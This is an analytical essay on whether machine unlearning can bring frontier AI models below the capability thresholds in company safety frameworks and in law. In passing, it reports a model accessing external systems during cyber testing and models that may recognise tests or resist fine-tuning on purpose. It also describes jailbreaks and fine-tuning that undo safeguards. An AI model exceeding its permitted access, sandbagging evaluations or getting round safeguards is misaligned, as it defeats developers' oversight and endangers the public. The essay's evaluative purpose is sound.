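# Frontier safety framework capability thresholds as targets for unlearning and inability arguments

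## Capability thresholds, unlearning and the inability argument

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing its most capable models and managing severe risks from them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn any of these practices into law. The wording differs from company to company, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a common pattern. The developer identifies capabilities that could do great harm, sets a capability threshold for each (the level above which it must add safeguards), and explains how it will measure a model against that threshold.

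When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the model as having reached its High threshold for biology and chemistry and added safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did much the same in 2025, after tests that could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A model can therefore be treated as having reached a threshold simply because its developer failed to show that it hadn't.

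Machine unlearning might bring a model that has crossed a capability threshold back below it. If the model is too capable in one narrow field, the developer could perhaps remove that capability, leave the rest intact, and argue that the model is now unable to cause the harm. Whether this works depends on what counts as being below the threshold, and on whether the evidence would still be valid for a model that was deliberately made to score low.

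### What unlearning does to a model

A language model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, or weights. Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Most methods start from a corpus of examples to forget. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a model that no longer shows anything the corpus demonstrates but performs as well as before on unrelated tasks. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the model's error on its training text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts them to raise the error on the forget corpus. Other methods look for the parameters or neurons that carry the unwanted knowledge and edit or prune them. The developer usually still has a copy of the original model, meaning the model before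 unlearning.

Unlike unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge, training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place. The developer shows the model many dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines requests of that kind. A user who finds a phrasing that the refusals don't cover still gets an answer that draws on everything the model learned, whereas a model that had really lost the material would have nothing useful to offer even if it complied.

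*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing training data's influence on a model's parameters from suppressing unwanted content in its outputs. Nobody can look up a fact in a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database, so most unlearning methods for generative AI only make certain outputs less likely. Bogen and colleagues think these methods resemble alignment training more than forgetting. If they are right, much of what is called unlearning is closer to refusal training than the name suggests.

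One way to tell the difference is to train the unlearned model a little more and see whether the removed knowledge or ability returns, which is called relearning. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning (a short bout of extra training) on a handful of examples was enough to bring it back. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard when the attacker can change the weights. A model can do well on every question put to it after unlearning and still have very little tamper resistance.

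### Safety cases, and four reasons the diamond is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. Unlike a framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models, a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues say it must contain a safety objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Their example of an objective is keeping the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

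The usual vocabulary for the arguments comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the UK AI Security Institute's own templates, including one for cyber risk, directly to that vocabulary. Clymer and colleagues imagine a robber and a diamond, and ask why someone might be confident that the robber will not steal the diamond.

An inability argument claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it, or its user, tried. This has to hold in any setting the model might realistically end up in, including on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, or on the open internet with every restriction removed. A control argument accepts that the model might be dangerous if it were free, and relies on monitoring, isolation and similar measures to stop it. A trustworthiness argument accepts that the model could cause harm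 despite such measures, but claims that it won't. In a deference argument, people accept the judgment of an AI adviser that the model is safe, having already established the adviser's credibility. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four arguments in that order as models grow stronger.

Developers want inability arguments because users can get around refusals and filters. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers running biological weapons tests had bypassed these safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns.

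To make an inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) first lists the strategies an attacker might use. Testing directly whether a model can help build a weapon would be reckless, so the team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for steps of the dangerous activity, such as answering questions about bioweapon development. The tasks must be chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategy. The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues want the model to fail the proxy tasks even after supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations of them, and to keep failing as people modify it during deployment.

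They rate inability arguments highly for strength and for how soon a developer could make them, but poorly for how far they scale. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. Unlearning is attractive here because it might preserve an inability argument for one kind of harm in a model that is otherwise very capable.

Yet Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning as a control argument rather than an inability argument. The developer filters certain facts out of the training data or erases them from the model afterwards, then keeps checking whether the model has relearned them and erases them again if it has. This only makes sense while the developer controls the model, and secure weights are a stated precondition of every control argument they discuss. They also rate the argument's maximum strength as weak to moderate,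 because many routes to harm, such as persuading a human to help, don't depend on specific facts, and erasing the underlying skills might damage the model's general reasoning. Their classification seems right for unlearning that is easily reversed. To support an inability argument, unlearning would have to withstand whatever the attacker can do, which includes retraining the model if its weights are public.

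### Two standards for success

Suppose a developer has applied unlearning to a model and wants to know whether it worked. The standard answer in machine learning is to compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without the data in question. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call this the "gold standard", and they keep the quotation marks on. Write D for the training data, F for the part to forget, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Retraining equivalence then requires

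U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F)

The sign ≈ means that the two models are similar by some agreed statistical measure. It cannot mean identical, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data produce different models. The standard originated in concerns about privacy. If someone asks a company to delete their personal data, the data may still influence the model, so the natural comparison is a model that was never trained on the data. For hazardous knowledge, the closest real examples of the right-hand side are filtered models, which developers train from the start on data without the hazardous material.

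The rival standard is the threshold target. It drops the comparison with another model and looks at what people could do with this one. Fix a threat t, such as the production of a particular class of weapon, and an actor a, such as a novice with a modest budget. Let E(a) be every form of elicitation within that actor's means, and let C(M, t, e) be the dangerous capability that model M reaches on the threat under elicitation e. With T(t) for the capability threshold and m for a margin stated in advance, unlearning succeeds if

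max C(M, t, e), over all e in E(a), ≤ T(t) − m

The highest capability that the actor can reach, by any means open to them, must be below the threshold by the stated margin. Someone who can only type into a chat window has a much smaller E(a) than someone who has downloaded the weights, so the same model can pass for one and fail for the other. We also need to specify what C measures. A test score is the easy choice, but uplift is closer to what most people worry about. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone.

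Neither standard implies the other. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 40% on an expert-written test, the margin is one point, and all scores come from ordinary prompting.

| Model (all figures invented) | Score | At least one point below 40%? | Equivalent to retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | No | No |
| Retrained without the hazardous data | 46% | No | Yes, by definition |
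| Unlearned | 38% | Yes | No |

The retrained model fully meets the standard of retraining equivalence because the hazardous data had no influence on it. It still scores six points above the threshold, so a developer who released it because of its clean training history would be releasing a model that the developer's own framework classes as dangerous. The unlearned model scores 38%, which is below the threshold, but it is far from equivalent to the retrained model because it does worse on the test than a model that never saw the material.

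Suppose light fine-tuning then restores nearly all of the unlearned model's original ability, raising its score to 58%. The earlier 38% accurately measured what ordinary prompting elicits, but it was very weak evidence of the maximum over E(a) for anyone able to fine-tune. This model would pass if the formula had no elicitation clause, but with the clause it fails by a wide margin, at least for any actor who can do that fine-tuning.

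The retrained model is useful even to a developer who doesn't care about retraining equivalence as such. If the same light fine-tuning raised it only from 46% to 49% (again, invented figures), then the unlearned model's 20-point jump couldn't be mostly new learning, and the knowledge must have been there all along. Without the retrained model for comparison, it would be much harder to tell whether the fine-tuning restored an old ability or taught a new one. The distinction doesn't matter for the threshold target, since 58% is too high either way, but it would matter to anyone trying to repair the method.

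A single elicitation that pushes the score over the threshold is enough to show that the model exceeds it. To show that the model stays below it, the developer needs an upper bound on the maximum score over E(a). Testers only try part of E(a), so the best score they find is a lower bound, however many attempts fail. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between these bounds is poorly understood. Fine-tuning can miss a capability because the demonstrations use a different strategy from the one the model would use, the optimisation goes wrong, or there is too little data. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist fine-tuning on purpose. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes low scores harder to trust.

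The margin m is meant to cover some of this gap. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus further training with a tenth of the computation used in its initial training, which is far more than a light fine-tune. A margin in percentage points is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many points those improvements and that training would add to the model's score. That number could be very different for an unlearned model than for one that was weak to begin with.

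### Harmless data, dangerous answers

A model that never saw the hazardous material could still score as high as the invented 46% on a test of it, for a general reason that Bogen and colleagues give. Removal works on discrete items in a dataset, such as a paper on designing viruses. It can't reach what they call latent information, the patterns a model learns across many items, none of which need be objectionable. For example, formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from an ordinary high school chemistry curriculum taken as a whole, so a model that learned the curriculum may be able to produce them even if none appeared in its training data. Removing all of high school chemistry would prevent this, but it would also make the model useless for many innocent purposes.

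This makes the set F hard to choose. An F that is too narrow leaves the capability in place, while one that is too broad also removes knowledge that students and drug researchers need. Retraining equivalence doesn't help with this choice because it only defines what it means to have removed F. A developer can satisfy it perfectly for the wrong set.

Bogen and colleagues support the point with a real image generator, CommonCanvas, which was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. This excluded unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because he appeared in people's licensed holiday photographs. This is good evidence that data removal can miss traces of its target. It is weaker evidence for the chemistry argument, because the model learned from pictures of Mickey Mouse and did not have to assemble him from unrelated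 parts. The chemistry example is a thought experiment, and it shows that a capability can survive the removal of its data but not how much of it would. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a formula is a long way from a weapon. Some dangerous tasks may depend on obscure details that a model could not work out from textbook knowledge, and data removal could work rather well for those.

Users can also bring knowledge back by pasting a removed document into the prompt. The model may then reason about it much as if the unlearning had never taken place. This is consistent with retraining equivalence, because a model retrained without the document would do the same. Under the threshold formula, this counts as one more elicitation, provided the actor could get the document. If the actor already has it, the relevant measure is uplift, such as whether the model can explain the steps the actor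 was stuck on.

Under the latent information argument, a developer who adopts the threshold target also can't excuse a remaining capability by saying that it deleted the data, and it still has to keep the capability from returning. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild an unlearned capability, such as a chemical synthesis, by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept, or may find a different synthesis that uses other materials. To get below the threshold and stay there, a developer may have to remove some of that harmless knowledge. Only measurements can show how much general usefulness the model would lose.

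### The case for the threshold target

Even so, there are good reasons to aim at the threshold. People fear that somebody could do something terrible with the model's help, and the threshold is the developer's own statement of how much help is too much. A virology paper's influence on the parameters does no harm by itself. The target also allows a fair comparison of methods, because a suppression method that attackers can't undo counts as a success whatever remains in the parameters, while a clean removal that leaves the capability intact counts as a failure.

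The threshold target is also cheaper to check than retraining equivalence. Checking retraining equivalence properly means retraining the model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large model and is what unlearning is supposed to avoid. Checking the threshold target requires only tests, most of which the developer should already be running under its framework. Success also doesn't depend on deciding which documents belong in F, because the tests measure what the model can do.

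However, the target is only as good as the threshold. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must justify the choice of threshold and explain why a system below it is safe enough to deploy. A developer that set its threshold carelessly could meet the target and still release a dangerous model. Bogen and colleagues would add that safety isn't a property of the model alone, since one harmless-looking detail may be the missing piece for a user who has all the others. Including the actor in the formula only partly addresses this, because no developer knows what every user already has.

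The other difficulty is specific to unlearning and seems more serious. In an ordinary inability argument, the developer builds the most capable model it can and finds that it fails the proxy tasks, so the low score is reasonable evidence of wider weakness. An unlearned model scores low because its developer worked to lower the score, quite possibly using material that resembles the test. The argument depends on a link between the proxy tasks and the real activity, but people observed that link in models that had not undergone unlearning. An unlearned model might lose the answers to a few thousand exam questions and keep most of the capability those questions were meant to measure.

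## Whether a framework assesses the model before or after mitigation

After using unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, a developer usually has both the original and a lower-scoring copy, and must decide which to compare with the capability threshold. If it compares the original, the model has reached the threshold, and the unlearning is a safeguard whose strength the developer must demonstrate. If it compares the copy, the model may be below the threshold, in which case most of the framework's requirements no longer apply. Published frameworks differ on which model to assess, and some are unclear.

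### Google's framework, step by step

The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels. Google sets them by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities the model would need. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

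Google's process starts with an inherent risk assessment, which estimates the risks the model could contribute to without mitigations. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs early warning evaluations to see how close the model is to each threshold, and tries to give it suitable supporting software and extra computation. Google then applies security mitigations, which stop people from stealing or altering the weights, and deployment mitigations, such as safety fine-tuning and monitoring, which stop people with access to the model from misusing it. Next, Google estimates the remaining risk in a residual risk assessment, which it supplements with a safety case if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level. Finally, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

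Most of this does not apply to a model that has reached no threshold. Google deems such a model's risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm. This is an inability argument written into company policy, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. If a Critical Capability Level is the minimum needed for severe harm, a model without those capabilities can't cause it. The argument still assumes that Google found all the important routes to harm, and that its tests would have revealed the capability if the model had it. Unlearning mainly casts doubt on the second assumption.

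The rule requires a model to be below both the tracked and the critical levels in every domain. If unlearning moved a model from above the critical level for biological weapons to just above the tracked level, Google would no longer need a safety case but would still have to assess the residual risk. Unlearning virology would also not be enough to satisfy the rule if the model had reached the threshold for cyberattacks.

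### Training or mitigation?

Google's framework doesn't mention unlearning or the removal of training data. How Google would classify an unlearned model therefore depends on whether it counts unlearning as part of building the model or as a mitigation applied to it.

The text of Google's framework gives decent support for counting unlearning as part of building the model. Google assesses various checkpoints (saved states of a model) and versions, and "model" in the framework can mean any of them, so the unlearned version could be the model under assessment. Google also defines deployment mitigations as measures against the misuse or misaligned "expression" of critical capabilities. This presupposes that the model has those capabilities, and a measure that really removed a capability would leave nothing to express. Companies also make many decisions about what goes into a model's training.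 Nobody would call leaving out a cookery forum a deployment mitigation, and leaving out virology papers differs mainly in motive.

However, Google lists safety post-training as a deployment mitigation, and most unlearning fits that description because it is further training, after the main training run, to make the model safer. Bogen and colleagues' view that unlearning mostly resembles alignment training supports this classification. Google also treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and an unlearned copy shares that run with the original. If the original has reached a threshold, then in a fairly natural sense the model has reached it, whatever the copy scores.

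The difference matters when, for example, the original model has reached the critical level for biological weapons but the copy scores below both the critical and tracked levels.

| | Unlearning counts as part of building the model | Unlearning counts as a mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached the critical level? | No | Yes |
| Safety case | Google need not write one | Google must write one before general external release |
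| Other deployment mitigations | The framework requires none | Google must add them if unlearning leaves too much risk |
| Security for the unlearned weights | The framework recommends no level | Google recommends Security Level 2+, with exceptions |

The lenient classification removes the requirement for a safety case when one is most needed. Because the developer worked to lower the score, outsiders would want to know how the unlearning worked, which material it used, how the testers tried to undo it, and why the tests still measure what they used to. Google's below-threshold rule would not require a safety case that answered these questions.

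The text seems to favour treating unlearning as a mitigation but a filtered model as a model in its own right, because a filtered model has its own foundational training run and no more capable version of it need exist. Two models with identical scores could then be classified differently because of their histories, which sounds more like retraining equivalence than a threshold target. But history is useful evidence, because a model that once had a capability might relearn it, and a developer should have to rule that out before claiming that the capability is gone. A sensible rule would count unlearning as a mitigation until the unlearned model has withstood whatever fine-tuning its users could do, and only then allow the developer to class it as below the threshold.

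### Capabilities that go down

Google carries out another full assessment of a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and if Google believes that these could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Unlearning alone produces neither new capabilities nor performance gains, so it does not trigger another full assessment. The framework contains no procedure for moving a model from above a threshold to below it. The nearest provision concerns alert thresholds, which Google sets slightly before the critical levels as an early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold, but this does not change the model's classification.

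As a result, a model's classification could depend on whether Google applies unlearning before or after its formal assessment. Suppose Google finds in that assessment that a model has reached the critical level for biological weapons, and then applies unlearning. Unlearning doesn't increase capability, so it wouldn't trigger a new assessment, and the old classification would presumably stand. If Google applied the same unlearning first, the unlearned copy would be the first model formally assessed, and it might be classified as below every threshold. Google says that it manages risk on various checkpoints throughout development, so it might well notice what the original could do. But the framework makes the full assessment a condition of external release, and the original may never be released.

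Relearning increases a model's capability, so Google's procedure covers it in principle, but it could be easy to miss in practice. Google decides whether a new version needs a full assessment by looking at factors such as the model's provenance, size and scores on general benchmarks. Fine-tuning that restored one narrow area of biology might hardly change those scores. Google says that it "may" also run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations. For an unlearned model, it would be much safer to require those tests after every further round of training, even training unrelated to biology.

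### OpenAI's before-and-after scores

OpenAI used to deal with this problem by rating each model both before and after mitigation. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on different versions of the model. For the rating before mitigation, it would test base models with tailored prompts, and versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. It would then test the model with its mitigations, again looking for the worst known case.

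OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating after mitigation was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. The rating before mitigation determined how well the company had to protect the model from theft. OpenAI illustrated the ratings with a made-up scorecard, in which mitigation lowered a model's overall rating for autonomy from medium to low. With extensive supporting software, the model could buy itself extra server space before mitigation but failed to do so afterwards.

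Unlearning fits this scheme very well. If the original were rated high and the unlearned copy medium, OpenAI could release the copy but would have to guard the original as a high-risk model. OpenAI also named "redacting training data" as a possible mitigation, alongside refusals and limiting access to trusted users. With unlearning, the company already has the version before mitigation, but for a model trained on redacted data, that version may never have existed. To assess it, the company would have to train a second model on the unredacted data, at great expense, or estimate what such a model could do.

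A rating after mitigation can fall for very different reasons. A model that refuses questions about pathogens can score as badly on a test of them as one that has lost the knowledge. The worst-case testing that OpenAI promised might distinguish the two, but only if the testers tried hard enough to get past the refusals. Access restrictions fit a rating based on tests even less well, because testing a model can't show who has access to it. Yet OpenAI suggested that limiting deployment to trusted parties could be enough to bring the rating back to medium.

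### Version 2 and the safeguards approach

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two ratings. In its change log, the company called rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and promised to assess each safeguard on its own merits. It kept two thresholds, High and Critical. Before deployment, a model that reaches High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It also needs appropriate security during development. OpenAI added that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". The company now expects a model that crosses a threshold to stay above it, with safeguards in place.

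Version 2 is also unusually explicit about unlearning. An appendix lists possible safeguards against malicious users, including unlearning or training-data filtering that erases specific knowledge from the model. OpenAI groups this with refusal training under a claim called robustness, that users can't cause the harm because they can't draw out the necessary capability. This claim is very close to an inability argument, but OpenAI offers it as a reason for deploying a model that has reached High. OpenAI also puts data filtering in the same category, even though filtering can happen before the model exists. It calls the list illustrative and says that many of the techniques need further research, so the list doesn't commit OpenAI to using any of them.

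The evidence that OpenAI suggests for robustness tests refusals well but is much less useful for assessing unlearning. OpenAI lists red-teaming that measures how often attackers succeed with a given amount of resources, the number of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) found in past deployments, and public bounties for finding new ones. To assess unlearning, the developer also needs to know how quickly further training brings the knowledge back.

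Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI's rules for measuring capability could lead to a different classification. To see what a model can do apart from its refusals, the company tests a version of the deployment candidate that almost never refuses on safety grounds, creating a separate variant if necessary. An unlearned model may not be refusing at all, in which case turning off refusals wouldn't restore the capability and the model could score below High. If the measurement rules govern and OpenAI regards the unlearned copy as the deployment candidate, the model might not be High in the first place, whereas under the safeguards appendix it is a High model with one more protection. The appendix is the better guide to what OpenAI meant because it names unlearning directly, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the document how the two fit together.

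This ambiguity matters less because OpenAI says that testing should reflect the access people will have. Its example is fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights, as it later did with gpt-oss. If a little fine-tuning can restore an unlearned model's original capability, that capability would then show up during the assessment. The framework also covers significant changes in deployment conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, so a developer that released an unlearned model through a chat window and later offered fine-tuning would have to reassess it.

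Like Google, OpenAI is clearer about capabilities that rise than about ones that fall. If a model didn't reach High, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes from it, or distils from it by training a smaller model on its outputs, ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. OpenAI gives no matching rule for versions of a model that did reach High. A cautious reader would assume they are also High until someone shows otherwise, but this is an inference.

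AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, says the new framework explains more clearly than the old one how evaluations and mitigations fit together. It also objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. This objection applies especially to unlearning, because OpenAI asks for an efficacy threshold for every safeguard but doesn't give one for how much fine-tuning an unlearned model must withstand.

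### What has happened to OpenAI's framework since

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as preparation for another version of the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

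No third version seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and from there to the public. The company was also still using the old levels. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards for its release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to a model it released to a small group of vetted customers. In both cases the rating described what the model could do, and the safeguards didn't lower it.

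The new material offers little support for unlearning. In August, OpenAI named monitoring, alignment and security as its three reinforcing safeguards, none of which involves removing knowledge. At the end of November, it proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that OpenAI saw perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI treats it as a rough equivalent of IQ. Successful unlearning is narrow, so it should hardly change a model's perplexity on ordinary text. If such thresholds replaced those for specific dangers, unlearning could no longer bring a model below one. This is only a proposal so far, and it seems to address loss of control over very capable systems more than help for weapon makers.

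### Other companies' rules

Several companies adopted an approach closer to OpenAI's original one. Microsoft's 2025 framework allows deployment only if the risk after mitigation is medium or lower. Meta's framework from the same year calls for mitigations that reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk before release. Under either rule, successful unlearning could count directly towards the rating that decides whether the company can release the model. It would count in the same way as refusals and monitoring, since the target is a level of risk and the company can choose how to reach it.

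Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, came closest to the aim of unlearning because its responses included disabling dangerous capabilities. Amazon's mitigations include safeguards on training data, which suit filtered models better than unlearned ones. Of these companies, only OpenAI mentions unlearning by name, in a single line of an appendix.

### What the law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats data removal as a mitigation. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and to explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or mitigations that people circumvent. Measure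 5.1 requires mitigations to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to release the model. Its examples include filtering and cleaning training data, as well as changing a model's behaviour for safety. It doesn't name unlearning, but the list isn't exhaustive.

This is a fairly good fit for a threshold target. A developer could argue that its unlearned model belongs in a lower tier, but would have to allow for relearning, either in the safety margin or in its account of the mitigation. The reference to fine-tuning attacks makes it hard to justify releasing the weights of a model that has passed only question-and-answer tests.

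California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, apply mitigations based on the results, and review the assessments and mitigations before deployment. It doesn't specify whether developers should assess a model before or after unlearning. But because a company must follow the framework it publishes, an ambiguity like Google's could lead to a dispute over whether the company kept its legal commitments.

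OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document bases decisions on the risk left after safeguards. It also contains the most relevant provision in any of OpenAI's documents for a model that has become less dangerous. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models, and it won't consider an update necessary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The provision lets OpenAI skip a report update, but it doesn't provide a way to reclassify an unlearned model. If the original model's risk was unacceptable, showing that the unlearned model is safer would be little evidence that its risk is acceptable.

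In the same document, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, which makes a low score harder to rely on. It also says it has classed models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. A developer that applied this caution consistently would have to extend it to unlearned models. Ruling out a capability in an unlearned model should require more evidence than usual, because the original model is known to have had it.

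### The original model after release

Unlearning changes only the copy it is applied to, so the original model still has every capability that worried the developer, and a thief who obtained it wouldn't need to reverse the unlearning. Developers have good reasons to keep the original, since they may want to build later versions from it, check how much useful knowledge the unlearning removed, or offer it to vetted researchers.

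OpenAI's 2023 framework handled this well because it tied security to the model's rating before mitigation, so releasing a safer copy would not have relaxed the protection of the original. Version 2 reaches a similar result by requiring its High security standard, which includes strict limits on access and strong authentication, for any model that reaches High. The law SB 53 also covers the original, because it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and a model kept inside the company is still unreleased even if a copy is widely downloaded.

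Google's definitions are less helpful here. If the original and the copy count as one model because they share a training run, and Google classes that model as below every threshold, the recommended security for the original would lapse as well. Google almost certainly doesn't intend this. The simplest fix would be to classify each set of weights separately, so that a low score for the copy could not reduce the original's protection.

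For models that reach its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+. This is the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of a very sophisticated theft. That is plausible for direct theft, but if a more capable group stole the original model, from before unlearning, and published it, those people could download it and the unlearning would not protect anyone.

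A model with hacking skills could cause harm even if nobody steals it. According to eWeek, OpenAI tightened its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A developer could remove hacking skills from the model it sells and still have an original that can break out of a test environment. Deleting the original would remove both this risk and the risk of theft, although the company could presumably train a similar model from the same data. Deletion would also make the unlearning harder to check, since nobody could compare the unlearned model with the original.

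## How Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed its biological weapons threshold

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines its biological weapons thresholds by how much a model would help somebody build such a weapon. Nobody can measure that directly, so the company gives the model exams and practical tasks, consults experts, occasionally runs experiments with human participants, and then makes a judgement. A developer that wanted to use unlearning to bring a model below the threshold would have to change that judgement as well as the exam scores.

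### Two thresholds in words

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. It has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic's reports on individual models call these CB-1 and CB-2. They derive from the CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

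| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CBRN-3: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy any of the four kinds of weapon | CB-1: the model significantly helps such people to acquire and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Higher threshold | CBRN-4: the model substantially improves the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme that already has experts | CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon |

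The higher threshold changed a lot, while the lower one changed little apart from the removal of two kinds of weapon and the addition of a condition about catastrophic damage. For the higher threshold, Anthropic asked in 2025 whether the model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. It now asks whether, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the model could replace a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

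Both versions measure help against the world of 2023. For CBRN-3, Anthropic considered attackers with funding, up to a year and no initial expertise, and compared what they could do with full access to the model against what they could do with 2023-level online resources. It conceded in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. For CB-2, the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while CB-1 no longer has a stated baseline. A fixed baseline is fairly strict on an unlearned model, because the developer can't excuse a remaining capability by pointing out that newer models from other companies have it too.

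In version 2.2, a model that crossed CBRN-3 needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least that strong for CB-1, including classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers) and access controls for trusted users. For CB-2, it would extend these protections to more kinds of use.

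Anthropic also recommends, for the industry as a whole, that the developer of a CB-1 model make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An inability argument based on unlearning could in principle show this for the version the developer sells, but it would not cover theft of the original model.

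### From words to tests

Anthropic used to rely on tests chosen in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. It stopped doing this in October 2024, with version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a rule that required a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold, saying the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. This is a problem for the threshold target, which needs a margin stated in advance.

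Version 2.2 instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that the model was well below each threshold. It had to map the most likely and serious threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers couldn't elicit useful results with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, and to forecast informally how far scores might rise before the next round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

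A developer would have trouble meeting two of these requirements with an unlearned model. The first is that Anthropic had to explain its test results. For an unlearned model, the obvious explanation is that its developer trained it to fail the tests, which isn't evidence of any wider weakness.

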